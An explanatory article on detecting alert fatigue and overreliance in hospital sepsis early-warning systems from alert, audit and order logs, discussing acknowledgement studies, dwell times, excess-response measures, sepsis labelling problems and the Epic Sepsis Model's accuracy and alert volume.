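# Alert fatigue and overreliance in hospital early-warning systems: how to test for them from logs

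## What hospital alerts record and how responses to them go wrong

Hospital early-warning systems are software that scores patients for sepsis or deterioration and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold or a simple rule is met. Deterioration is any worsening that may end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, and sepsis is one of its causes. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites a much higher estimate of 21.4 million deaths for 2021.

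Prescott and colleagues report that early antibiotics, along with fluids, are the most effective first treatment for sepsis. They recommend antibiotics within an hour for anyone who may be in septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation), and for patients without shock whose most likely diagnosis is sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, staff have up to three hours to investigate, and should give antibiotics if they are still worried about infection.

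Those deadlines are firm, but the evidence for them is weak. Most of it is observational (the main meta-analysis pooled 42 studies with 190,896 patients), and the guideline panel rated its certainty as very low. Early antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in patients with shock, but the confidence intervals included no difference. Two randomised trials found no reduction in deaths, though most of their patients were not in shock and the early and late groups got antibiotics well under three hours apart. Of the patients whom doctors start treating for sepsis, 10–30% turn out not to have a bacterial infection. Those patients risk side effects without benefiting from the antibiotics, and unnecessary use increases resistance. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* therefore suggest deferring antibiotics and monitoring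 closely when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock. So an increase in treatment after an alert may be good or bad, depending on which patients were treated.

### From score to alert

The simplest scores add up points. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), for example, gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Machine-learning systems estimate risk from more of the patient's record, including laboratory results and past diagnoses. In both cases, software recalculates the score at intervals or as new data arrive, and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital or vendor has chosen. Often another rule suppresses repeat alerts for the same patient.

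The share of alerts that fire on patients who have, or soon develop, the condition is the positive predictive value. It depends on the threshold, and also on how rare the condition is. Prescott and colleagues describe a comparison of scores in 221,429 ambulance records, in which NEWS2 picked up 73.1% of the patients with sepsis and correctly passed over 81.6% of those without. That sounds respectable, but the positive predictive value was 6.5%. The three figures fit together if about 17 patients in every 1,000 had sepsis: the score then catches 12 or 13 of them, and flags about 181 of the other 983. (Hospital wards have a different mix of patients, and where sepsis is commoner the value rises.)

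An alert can reach staff in several forms. A pop-up interrupts whoever opens the patient's chart, and they have to click to get past it. An icon or a coloured number in the patient list doesn't interrupt anyone and may go unseen. A page or text message goes to a particular person, often a doctor or a member of the emergency team. In some hospitals, alerts go first to a monitoring nurse, who watches the scores for many wards and phones the bedside staff when a case looks real. Anyone who analyses the alerts later has to know which form they took, because that determines who could have responded and what record a response would have left.

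### One alert in the records

In a hypothetical case, a patient is recovering from bowel surgery. A nurse measures her vital signs at 14:00 and types them in at 14:06. At 14:15 the software recalculates her score, which passes the threshold and triggers an alert. Nobody has her chart open, so nobody sees the alert until 14:31, when her nurse opens the chart and a pop-up appears. He clicks "will notify physician" at once and rings the doctor at 14:33. The doctor examines her at about 14:40, and at 14:52 orders blood cultures, a lactate test and an antibiotic. The nurse draws the cultures at 15:05 and starts the antibiotic at 15:48.

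These events end up scattered over several systems. Details vary from hospital to hospital, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Step | Time | Where the time stamp sits | What the time stamp leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score computed | 14:15 | Log of the scoring software | How old the inputs were (here, 15 minutes) |
| Alert fired | 14:15 | Alert log | Whether anyone saw it |
| Alert displayed | 14:31 | Alert log for a pop-up; messaging server for a page | Whether anyone read it |
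| Chart opened | 14:31 | Audit log of the health record | Whether the alert was the reason |
| Alert acknowledged or overridden | 14:31 | Alert log | Whether any action followed |
| Doctor phoned | 14:33 | Telephone system at most, rarely linked to a patient | What the two of them said |
| Patient examined | about 14:40 | None, unless someone writes a note | When the examination took place, if the note came later |
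| Tests and antibiotic ordered | 14:52 | Order-entry system | Whether the alert prompted the order |
| Cultures drawn | 15:05 | Laboratory system | Whether the nurse scanned the label before or after the draw |
| Antibiotic given | 15:48 | Medication administration record, usually from a barcode scan | Whether the infusion started at the scan |

The delay from alert to antibiotic is 93 minutes measured from when the alert fired and 77 minutes from when the nurse saw it. The delay from the alert firing to the antibiotic order is 37 minutes. Most analyses also set a response window, the period after an alert in which an action counts as a response. With a three-hour window, this patient's antibiotic counts as a response, but so would an antibiotic that her surgeon had planned since the morning.

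An alert log records the time of each alert, the patient, the score, the recipient, how the alert was displayed and any response. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail a log from Epic, a widely used American health-record system. The alerts reminded staff in seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking, so the response rates don't apply to sepsis alerts, but the log has the same kinds of entry that a sepsis analyst needs. It stores when the alert fired, what triggered it (such as opening the chart), when someone responded, the action taken, the override reason and any orders signed from the alert.

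The log is also easy to misread. A postponed pop-up came back after ten minutes, or when someone reopened the chart, and each return got its own entry. The screening alert fired 2.7 times for every time staff completed it, and 12.7 times in one clinic, so counting rows would have counted the same alert repeatedly. The field for the action taken held the same value, "acknowledge/override warning", whether staff had finished the task or postponed it, so only the override reason distinguished the two.

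An acknowledgement records that someone opened or accepted an alert. An override records that someone dismissed it, with or without giving a reason. Neither shows what happened next. Chen and colleagues found that staff acknowledged completing the smoking questions in 55% of the 5,121 patient encounters where the alert fired, but had entered the answers in only 32%. Some staff may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked just to close the alert, but the log is the same in both cases.

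Passive alerts don't require a click, so the audit log may be the only record of a response. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes an audit log as a list of who accessed a record, when, from where, and what they viewed or changed. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) tried using such logs to track whether primary-care doctors opened the alerts in their electronic inboxes and what they did afterwards.

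Bedside conversations, glances through the door and decisions to check again in an hour leave no record in any of these systems. SCCM suggests that hospitals hold a "sepsis huddle", in which doctors, nurses and others meet at the bedside after a positive screen. If they agree to wait and no one writes a note, the log looks the same as if nobody had come.

### Fatigue and overreliance

The terms for what goes wrong come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, much of it in aviation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse, meaning neglect of it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that there are often so many because the people who set the threshold have not considered how rare the condition is. The use of NEWS2 in ambulances is a fair example.

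Alert fatigue is a form of disuse in which exposure to earlier alerts makes clinicians respond less to equally accurate ones. Accuracy has to be held equal because a nurse who answers fewer alerts after they become less accurate is behaving sensibly. To test for fatigue, an analyst also needs the alert burden, which is the number of alerts a clinician or unit received in a stated earlier period, such as the previous week. Much of the literature uses a looser definition. For instance, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit caused by false positives, and reports override rates above 90% for drug alerts. Fatigue could explain those rates, but so could a large number of inaccurate alerts.

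Overreliance means letting the system's output, or the lack of an alert, replace a judgement that would have been better without the system. It can lead to commission errors, where staff act on a wrong alert when they would not otherwise have acted, and omission errors, where they fail to act, or act late, because the system gave no alert.

Both terms go back to work for NASA by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail but their gauges could not. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students using it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges, and students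 followed it an average of 3.92 times. Yet aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can cause errors and still be worth having, so evidence of overreliance alone does not justify switching off a hospital's system.

Medical tasks show similar effects. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with simulated cases, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. Experience only partly reduces the effect. *Augmentation or erosion* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

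Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*: compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, and reliance, which is not acting when none does. The distinction emerged from *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which people partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Overreliance can be an excess of either. A ward may ignore most of its alerts and still watch patients without alerts less closely. The alert log has rows for studying compliance but none for reliance, which occurs when there is no alert, so an analyst studying reliance has to start from the patients who fell ill.

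*Deciding with the machine*, a nursing editorial (Limongi, 2026), illustrates both alert fatigue and overreliance. An experienced nurse dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex, and a novice puts off reporting a patient's decline because the system had flagged nothing. The novice's delay is clearly a mistake. The experienced nurse is harder to judge because she had examined her patients and thought them stable, so her dismissals may all have been correct.

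### Why a 90% override rate proves nothing

If 1,000 alerts have a positive predictive value of 10%, 100 of them fire for patients with the condition and 900 for patients without it. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would act on the 100 and dismiss the 900, an override rate of 90%.

A clinician who has stopped reading the alerts and dismisses nine in ten at random also has an override rate of 90%, but about 90 of the patients whose alerts she dismissed had the condition. A nervous colleague who acts on all the real alerts and 100 false ones has an override rate of 80%. He would look the best of the three on a hospital's dashboard, although he has treated 100 people who did not need treatment.

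A rising override rate isn't good evidence of fatigue either. If the hospital lowers its alert threshold and the positive predictive value drops from 10% to 5%, a clinician who overrides every false alert and no correct ones will go from overriding 90% of alerts to 95%. It can also be right to override a correct alert, for instance when the patient is already on antibiotics.

One solution is to judge each override against the patient's condition. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study in two Saudi hospitals, did this for drug alerts. It used set criteria to judge whether the software should have shown each alert and whether the clinician should have dismissed it. Doing the same for sepsis alerts requires knowing which patients had sepsis, and that is often disputed.

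### Excess response

Action after an alert is as ambiguous as inaction. Alerts fire when vital signs worsen, which staff can often see for themselves, so they would have given some of the antibiotics that follow an alert anyway. A laboratory study can test for this directly by recording people's answers before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts abandoned a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Hospital logs contain no such first answer, because staff like the nurse on the surgical ward decide only once, with the alert already in front of them.

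The substitute is a group of alerts that nobody saw. A silent alert is one that the software computes and logs but shows to no one. Excess response is the rate of action after displayed alerts minus the rate after comparable silent alerts:

$$E = \frac{a_d}{n_d} - \frac{a_s}{n_s}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of displayed alerts, and $a_d$ is the number of displayed alerts followed by the action within the response window. The counts $n_s$ and $a_s$ are the same for silent alerts.

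Suppose patients receive antibiotics within three hours of 120 of 400 displayed alerts (30%) and 88 of 400 silent ones (22%). The difference is 8 percentage points, or 32 extra courses of antibiotics. Without the silent alerts, an analyst might have credited the system with all 120. Even with 800 alerts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. That calculation also assumes the alerts are independent, which is wrong if a few patients or doctors account for many of them.

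The definition depends on the silent alerts being comparable to the ones shown. Silent alerts from the year before the system went live involve different staff and perhaps a different guideline, and those from another ward involve different patients. The best remedy is to choose at random which alerts to show, as some trials have done. Timing has to start when the alert fires in both groups, because a silent alert has no display time. Staff can postpone a pop-up and make it fire again, so it is safest to count only each patient's first alert.

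Whether a positive $E$ is good or bad depends on whether the alerts were right, so the analyst has to split it by alert correctness. Extra antibiotics are the intended effect among patients with sepsis, but point to commission errors among patients without it. If $E$ for equally accurate alerts shrinks as alert burden grows, and busier shifts do not explain it, fatigue is the likely cause. Because $E$ is a net figure, it can be zero when an alert prompts one doctor to treat and irritates another into waiting. Measuring omission errors requires a different comparison, between patients who fell ill with no alert and similar patients whose nurses and doctors had no alert system.

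### The sepsis label

That splitting depends on knowing which patients had sepsis, and no test can confirm this. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* treats the diagnosis as a clinical hypothesis about why a patient is getting worse, and Prescott and colleagues grade it as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. An analyst with thousands of alerts needs a yes or a no for each, and has to work it out from the record afterwards. Developers have the same problem. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out that machine-learning models usually learn from labelled past cases, and that no test confirms the labels.

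The usual recipe adapts an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. The version in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* has three parts:

- Suspicion of infection: the patient had antibiotics within 72 hours of a culture, or a culture within 24 hours of antibiotics.
- Organ trouble: the patient scored at least 2 on a scale of organ failure (SOFA in intensive care, the cruder qSOFA elsewhere) between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it.
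- Onset: sepsis began at the moment of suspicion, meaning the antibiotic order or the culture, whichever came earlier.

Clinicians chose to order both the antibiotics and the cultures. *Association of Postoperative Stress Hyperglycemia Ratio with Suspected Infection*, which uses the same time windows, acknowledges that they indicate clinical suspicion and do not confirm an infection. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* described a similar label under the heading "Gold Standard". It also defined onset differently, as the first hour when the organ score had risen by 2 points, which can be up to two days before the suspicion or a day after it. Whether an alert counts as early or late may therefore depend on the definition of onset.

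If the patient on the surgical ward was only dehydrated, giving her an antibiotic was a commission error, but the alert would still be counted as an accurate early warning. The alert worried the nurse, who called the doctor, who ordered cultures and the antibiotic to be safe. With those orders and a qSOFA of 2 from her low blood pressure and fast breathing, she met the recipe's criteria for sepsis, with onset at 14:52, 37 minutes after the alert. In the example of 1,000 alerts, if staff take cultures from and treat 90 of the 900 patients with false alerts, and all 90 meet the organ criterion, the measured positive predictive value rises from 10% to 19%.

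The same labeling method hides omission errors. If nobody suspects sepsis in a septic patient, perhaps because no alert fired, the patient gets no antibiotics and therefore no sepsis label, and the analyst counts the absence of an alert as correct.

Stricter labels also have problems. Requiring a positive blood culture would exclude most real cases, since only about 10–20% of sepsis patients have one, according to Prescott and colleagues. They also cite a study of 325 patients in which 31.4% of blood cultures were positive before antibiotics and 19.4% were positive a median of 70 minutes after, so prompt treatment can remove the evidence that it was needed. Clinicians can review the charts instead, but the notes they read were written by colleagues who had seen the alert and may have been influenced by it. Using death as the label avoids relying on anyone's suspicion of sepsis, but most patients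 with an alert survive, and many who die do so from other causes. A careful analyst will therefore repeat the analysis with two or three labels and check whether the result changes.

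## Mayo Clinic intensive care: sepsis alerts that were rarely acknowledged

Acknowledgements are an easy place to start with an alert log because an analyst can count them without deciding which patients had sepsis. In *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians in a medical intensive care unit would acknowledge sepsis alerts faster in the health record than by text page. They expected alerts in the health record to be acknowledged faster, but these performed far worse than text pages.

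Staff in the unit, at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, used a program named AWARE to view patient information. When the software detected severe sepsis (an older term for sepsis with organ dysfunction), a passive yellow icon appeared in AWARE and usually stayed for at least six hours. It turned green once staff had completed the treatment bundle, four steps that the guideline of the time recommended completing within three hours. Each participating clinician also received up to three simulated text pages per shift, at random. Clinicians had to acknowledge both the icons and the pages by e-mail, and the researchers timed how long they took.

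| | Icon in the record (real) | Text page (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts counted | 148 | 156 |
| Acknowledged | 5 (3%) | 80 (51%) |
| Median time to acknowledgement | 274 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Middle half of the times | 130–517 minutes | 1–32 minutes |

Only 12 of the unit's roughly 40 clinicians took part, and the researchers stopped the study after two of the planned four weeks, partly because of participants' feedback. All five replies to icons came from three people, while every participant answered at least one page.

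Only 28 patients triggered the 148 icons. The participants worked 60 shifts between them, with a median of two icons to acknowledge per shift and a maximum of five. These figures are consistent only if the researchers counted an icon once for every participant on duty. Six participants shared a shift one Saturday, so a single septic patient could have produced six missing e-mails even if one colleague was already handling the case. But the five replies could cover at most five patients, so at least 23 of the 28 had none.

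The gap between 3% and 51% is too wide to be due to chance, but the researchers changed both how the alert arrived and whether it was real. Real alerts tend to come when a patient is getting worse and the clinician is busy, perhaps already treating the sepsis, whereas simulated pages come at random times and require only a reply. Some of the real alerts were green icons, which meant that staff had already finished the bundle. So the result can't show that paging real alerts would have raised the rate to 51%, let alone that patients would have got antibiotics sooner. A fair comparison would randomize how each real alert is delivered.

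### The companion study in Florida

Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues attempted that comparison in a 54-bed intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville (*Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, 2016). At the start of a 12-hour shift, participating clinicians "claimed" their patients in the health record. If the software detected sepsis in a claimed patient, it alerted that clinician by pager, by a notification in the record or through an app on their own phone or tablet. To acknowledge the alert, the clinician had to log in to the record and respond there.

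The plan called for 240 alerts, but the study ended early with 48. The app delivered none of the 22 alerts assigned to it. Each time, the software failed to find the app running and sent the alert to a pager instead, most likely because clinicians had not opened or set up the app. The median time to acknowledgement was 169 minutes for the 14 alerts in the record and 102 minutes for the 34 sent by pager, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.15). Even 240 alerts might have been too few to detect a difference, because the researchers had assumed an average of 13 minutes and a standard deviation of 7, while the middle half of the pager times ran from 6 to 288 minutes.

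Clinicians in Florida acknowledged all 48 alerts, including the 14 that came only through the record. Eight months earlier, clinicians in Rochester had acknowledged 5 of 148. The difference probably came from the procedure rather than from how attentive the staff were. In Florida, every alert went to one clinician who had claimed the patient, and nobody had to switch to e-mail to answer it. Dziadzko and colleagues also counted acknowledgements however late they came, including one that took 34 hours.

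Other acknowledgements came too late to have affected treatment. Staff completed the bundle for 28 patients, and for about four in ten of them the clinician acknowledged the alert only afterwards. Dziadzko and colleagues suggest that clinicians often cared for the patient first and acknowledged the alert when they next had time. They warn that the acknowledgement time is probably not when anyone became aware of the alert. A patient with a long acknowledgement delay in the log may therefore have received prompt care.

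### Counting the alerts that nobody answered

Any hospital that logs acknowledgements can run the test these studies suggest. The test requires the share of alerts that staff acknowledge and the full distribution of the time they take to do so, with unanswered alerts included.

Leaving out unanswered alerts can distort the result badly. The 2-minute median in Rochester covers only the 80 pages that clinicians answered. Among all 156 pages, the halfway point is the 78th reply, one of the last three to arrive. Only about a quarter of the 156 got a reply within 2 minutes. The icons have no overall median because 97% of them never got a reply.

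Statisticians treat an unanswered alert as a censored observation: the analyst knows that it stayed open at least until observation ended, but not what would have happened later. Observation may end because the patient leaves the unit or the study closes. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses the time for which each alert was at risk of being answered:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

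Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of alerts still unacknowledged $t$ minutes after firing, $d_i$ is the number that staff acknowledge at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still unacknowledged and under observation just before $t_i$.

Suppose 100 alerts fire, each for a different patient. Staff acknowledge 20 of them at ten minutes, 30 of the other patients leave the unit at one hour, and staff acknowledge 20 of the remaining 50 alerts at two hours. The estimated share still open is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so staff have acknowledged an estimated 52%. A simple count gives 40%, because it treats the 30 departed patients as though staff had ignored their alerts for the full two hours. Dropping those patients gives 40 out of 70, or 57%.

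The method assumes that staff would have answered the censored alerts at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable for a patient who moves to another ward for lack of a bed, but not for one whose treatment is complete, because staff then have little reason to answer. Counting treatment before acknowledgement as a separate outcome is better. The analyst can then plot how many alerts staff have acknowledged, how many patients they treated before acknowledging the alert, and how many alerts remain open with no treatment.

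If the curve rises steeply for a few minutes and then goes flat, clinicians are answering at once or not at all. Jumps at the end of shifts suggest that people are clearing a backlog. The uncertainty estimate has to account for differences between clinicians, since every reply can come from just three people, as happened in Rochester. A low curve is evidence of fatigue only if it falls as alert burden grows, a relationship that researchers at Johns Hopkins have examined.

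### Unseen, unneeded or ignored

A missing click may mean that nobody saw the alert. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, 7 of 12 providers did not quickly notice an alert that didn't interrupt them, and the researchers had to direct them to it. Participants in Rochester reported that colleagues used AWARE unevenly and that residents had little interest in it, so some of the icons may have appeared in a program that the relevant doctor rarely opened. Alerts that don't interrupt anyone can make up most of a log. At one institution described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 92.7% of the 51.1 million hospital alert events in the first half of 2023 came from passive alerts or alerts that the software never displayed.

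An unacknowledged alert may also mean that the clinician saw it and didn't need it, because treatment had started or because she had examined the patient and found a cause other than sepsis. Or she may have ignored an alert that deserved a response. Only this last case could be a sign of fatigue, and even then she may have been treating another patient's cardiac arrest.

Other records can help explain why an alert was not acknowledged. If the audit log shows that no one opened the patient's chart during the response window, probably no one saw the alert, unless it also appeared on a patient list. If the antibiotic order came before the alert, the alert was probably unneeded. Manual review can be limited to cases in which a clinician opened the chart, the patient was untreated and sepsis later became clear.

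### Seconds on the screen

Software can also record how long each pop-up stays open. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) measured this "dwell time" at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, from the moment a pop-up appeared to the moment the clinician closed it, in tenths of a second. They discarded times over ten minutes, when the clinician had probably gone to do something else, and left out passive alerts and drug-interaction warnings, which they could not time accurately. Their data cover the 75 most common pop-ups, with 1.2 million firings and 3,796 clinicians over 17 months. The alerts covered problems ranging from missing body weights to unsafe blood products, and the analysis did not single out sepsis.

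Clinicians closed 67% of the hospital pop-ups in under three seconds and 26% in under two. The median time to close one was 2.4 seconds for hospital alerts overall but 5.2 seconds for those about patient safety. When a pop-up required a typed answer or a choice from a menu, the median was 7.1 seconds, though some of that time was spent typing or choosing.

A doctor can read a pop-up and still close it quickly. One of the Duke alerts read "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses", which takes about two seconds to read. A doctor who has seen a sepsis pop-up fifty times doesn't need to reread the standard wording, and may know from the patient's name that the warning is wrong. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* uses dismissal within one, two or three seconds as a marker of habit. The one-second limit is the most convincing, since hardly anyone could assess an alert's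 clinical content that fast. It is much harder to distinguish habit from experience at three seconds.

The Duke data also include a new clinic alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, which asked the doctor to choose or type a reason or a plan. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Elias and colleagues attribute the drop to growing familiarity. Doctors may have learned where to click, but the same pattern could appear if they had stopped reading the alert by the third month and still had to pick an answer to close it.

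To distinguish quick judgment from reflexive dismissal, an analyst needs to know which alerts were correct. Experienced clinicians who judge quickly should dismiss most wrong alerts fast and pause over the correct ones or act on them. If people dismiss alerts by reflex, dwell times and dismissal rates should be about the same for correct and wrong alerts. Elias and colleagues could not check this because their data did not link dwell time to later care. A sepsis analyst could link each pop-up to later orders, though a doctor may close the pop-up in a second and go straight to the bedside.

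### Fatigue as an explanation for failure

In *Impact of an emergency department electronic sepsis surveillance system on patient mortality*, Austrian, Jamin and colleagues (2017) attributed the disappointing results of a sepsis alert mainly to alert fatigue. The system was simple: abnormal vital signs or laboratory results triggered a pop-up. The researchers followed emergency patients with severe sepsis or septic shock from January 2013 to April 2015, and the alerts began in February 2014. They used an interrupted time series, projecting the earlier trend forward and checking for a jump or a change of slope when the alerts started.

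The alerts caught 80.4% of the patients with sepsis, but their positive predictive value was 14.6%, or about six false alerts for each correct one. The alerts had no effect on mortality. After adjustment, hospital stays were 16% shorter, but this result (p = 0.007) narrowly missed the study's significance threshold of 0.006.

Austrian and colleagues also assessed how clinicians responded to the alerts, but they base their explanation on the low positive predictive value, arguing that so many false alerts probably wore people out. The closest evidence for this in their main results is what clinicians did for patients with sepsis. They did not order the first lactate test any sooner or take blood cultures before antibiotics more often. Fatigue would produce this result, but so would doctors having already recognised most of these patients, or alerts firing too late to help. A low response rate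 wouldn't decide between these explanations either, because most of the alerts were false.

Fatigue that built up gradually should also have reduced any benefit from the alerts over time. The study's only sign of benefit, the shorter stay, appeared when the alerts began and showed no further change afterwards (0%, confidence interval −2% to 2%). This is weak evidence against fatigue, because length of stay depends on many things besides alerts, and staff could have stopped paying attention within the first few weeks.

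A positive predictive value of 14.6% isn't unusual, either. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a review, found values from 5.8% to 54%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Hospitals often retrain staff when they introduce an alert, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction, but the pooled result still makes it harder to assume that frequent false alerts cancel the benefit. Austrian and colleagues' other conclusion, that simple rules were not enough to improve outcomes, is much better supported by their data.

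### What trainees say about their alerts

Fatigue is hard to detect from logs, but researchers can also ask clinicians about it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of doctors in training at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The hospital's sepsis alert popped up whenever someone opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 62.5% complained of excessive alerts causing alert fatigue, and 77.5% found the alert unhelpful. However, only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and those most annoyed by the alert may have been the most likely to reply.

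These answers measure annoyance, and the survey did not check them against the alert log. The trainees' reasons also point to poor alerts as much as to tired doctors. Among the 67 who found at least one of the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 75% said that alerts fired for patients without sepsis and 69% said that they fired for patients already on treatment. Dismissing those alerts would be good judgement. Of those who knew the alert, 45% didn't know how to suppress it, and the pop-up had no option for a patient already receiving treatment. A doctor who had started antibiotics could see the same pop-up the next time they opened the chart, so the log would fill with apparent refusals.

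Clinicians can find some alerts less annoying than others and still respond to them less often. Harrison and colleagues also surveyed their participants, who rated the icons as slightly less disruptive than the pages. Yet the participants answered far more of the pages and preferred them for urgent alerts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which some clinicians said that poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. In a survey, these clinicians would appear free of fatigue even if they closed every pop-up without reading it.

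## The Epic Sepsis Model: alert volume and alerts that follow treatment

Sepsis alerts can fire for patients already on treatment, as the trainees at Penn State complained, and the log then records sensible dismissals as overrides. How often this happens depends partly on which data the software uses. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, the score that comes with Epic's health-record system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

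Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It multiplied each item of patient data by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

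### How accurate the two versions are

Michigan researchers tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered too imprecise.

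*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also reports that the validation found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, so about 70 of every 1,000 patients had it. The alert flagged 23 of them and about 158 of the other 930, or roughly 18% of all patients. Staff therefore had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

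The validation counted each hospital stay once, which *Transforming sepsis management* describes as typical for sepsis models. The number of alerts per case can be much higher when each alert is counted separately, because one patient can trigger many alerts and an analyst may count an alert as correct only if sepsis follows within a few hours.

These results are out of date for hospitals that have switched to the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested that version in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, where its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The second version still produces many false alerts. The table shows its results at thresholds that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each health system.

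| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value, per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| High scores per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
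| High scores per case during the whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable that early. In a hospital's own records, these patients would have sepsis but no usable score, and an analyst looking for omission errors should include them.

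When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell sharply but most remained false. The same rule did more harm at three Boston-area hospitals that ran the model's second version without retraining it or showing its alerts to staff, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, and it dropped to 0.53 with an eight-hour silence. An early false alert can suppress a correct one a few hours later, so an analyst needs to know the silencing rule before blaming staff for missing a patient.

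### Counting alerts at 24 hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how alert volume changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The study used scores from the first version of the model at hospitals in four health systems. It counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each hospital system, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were fewer patients.

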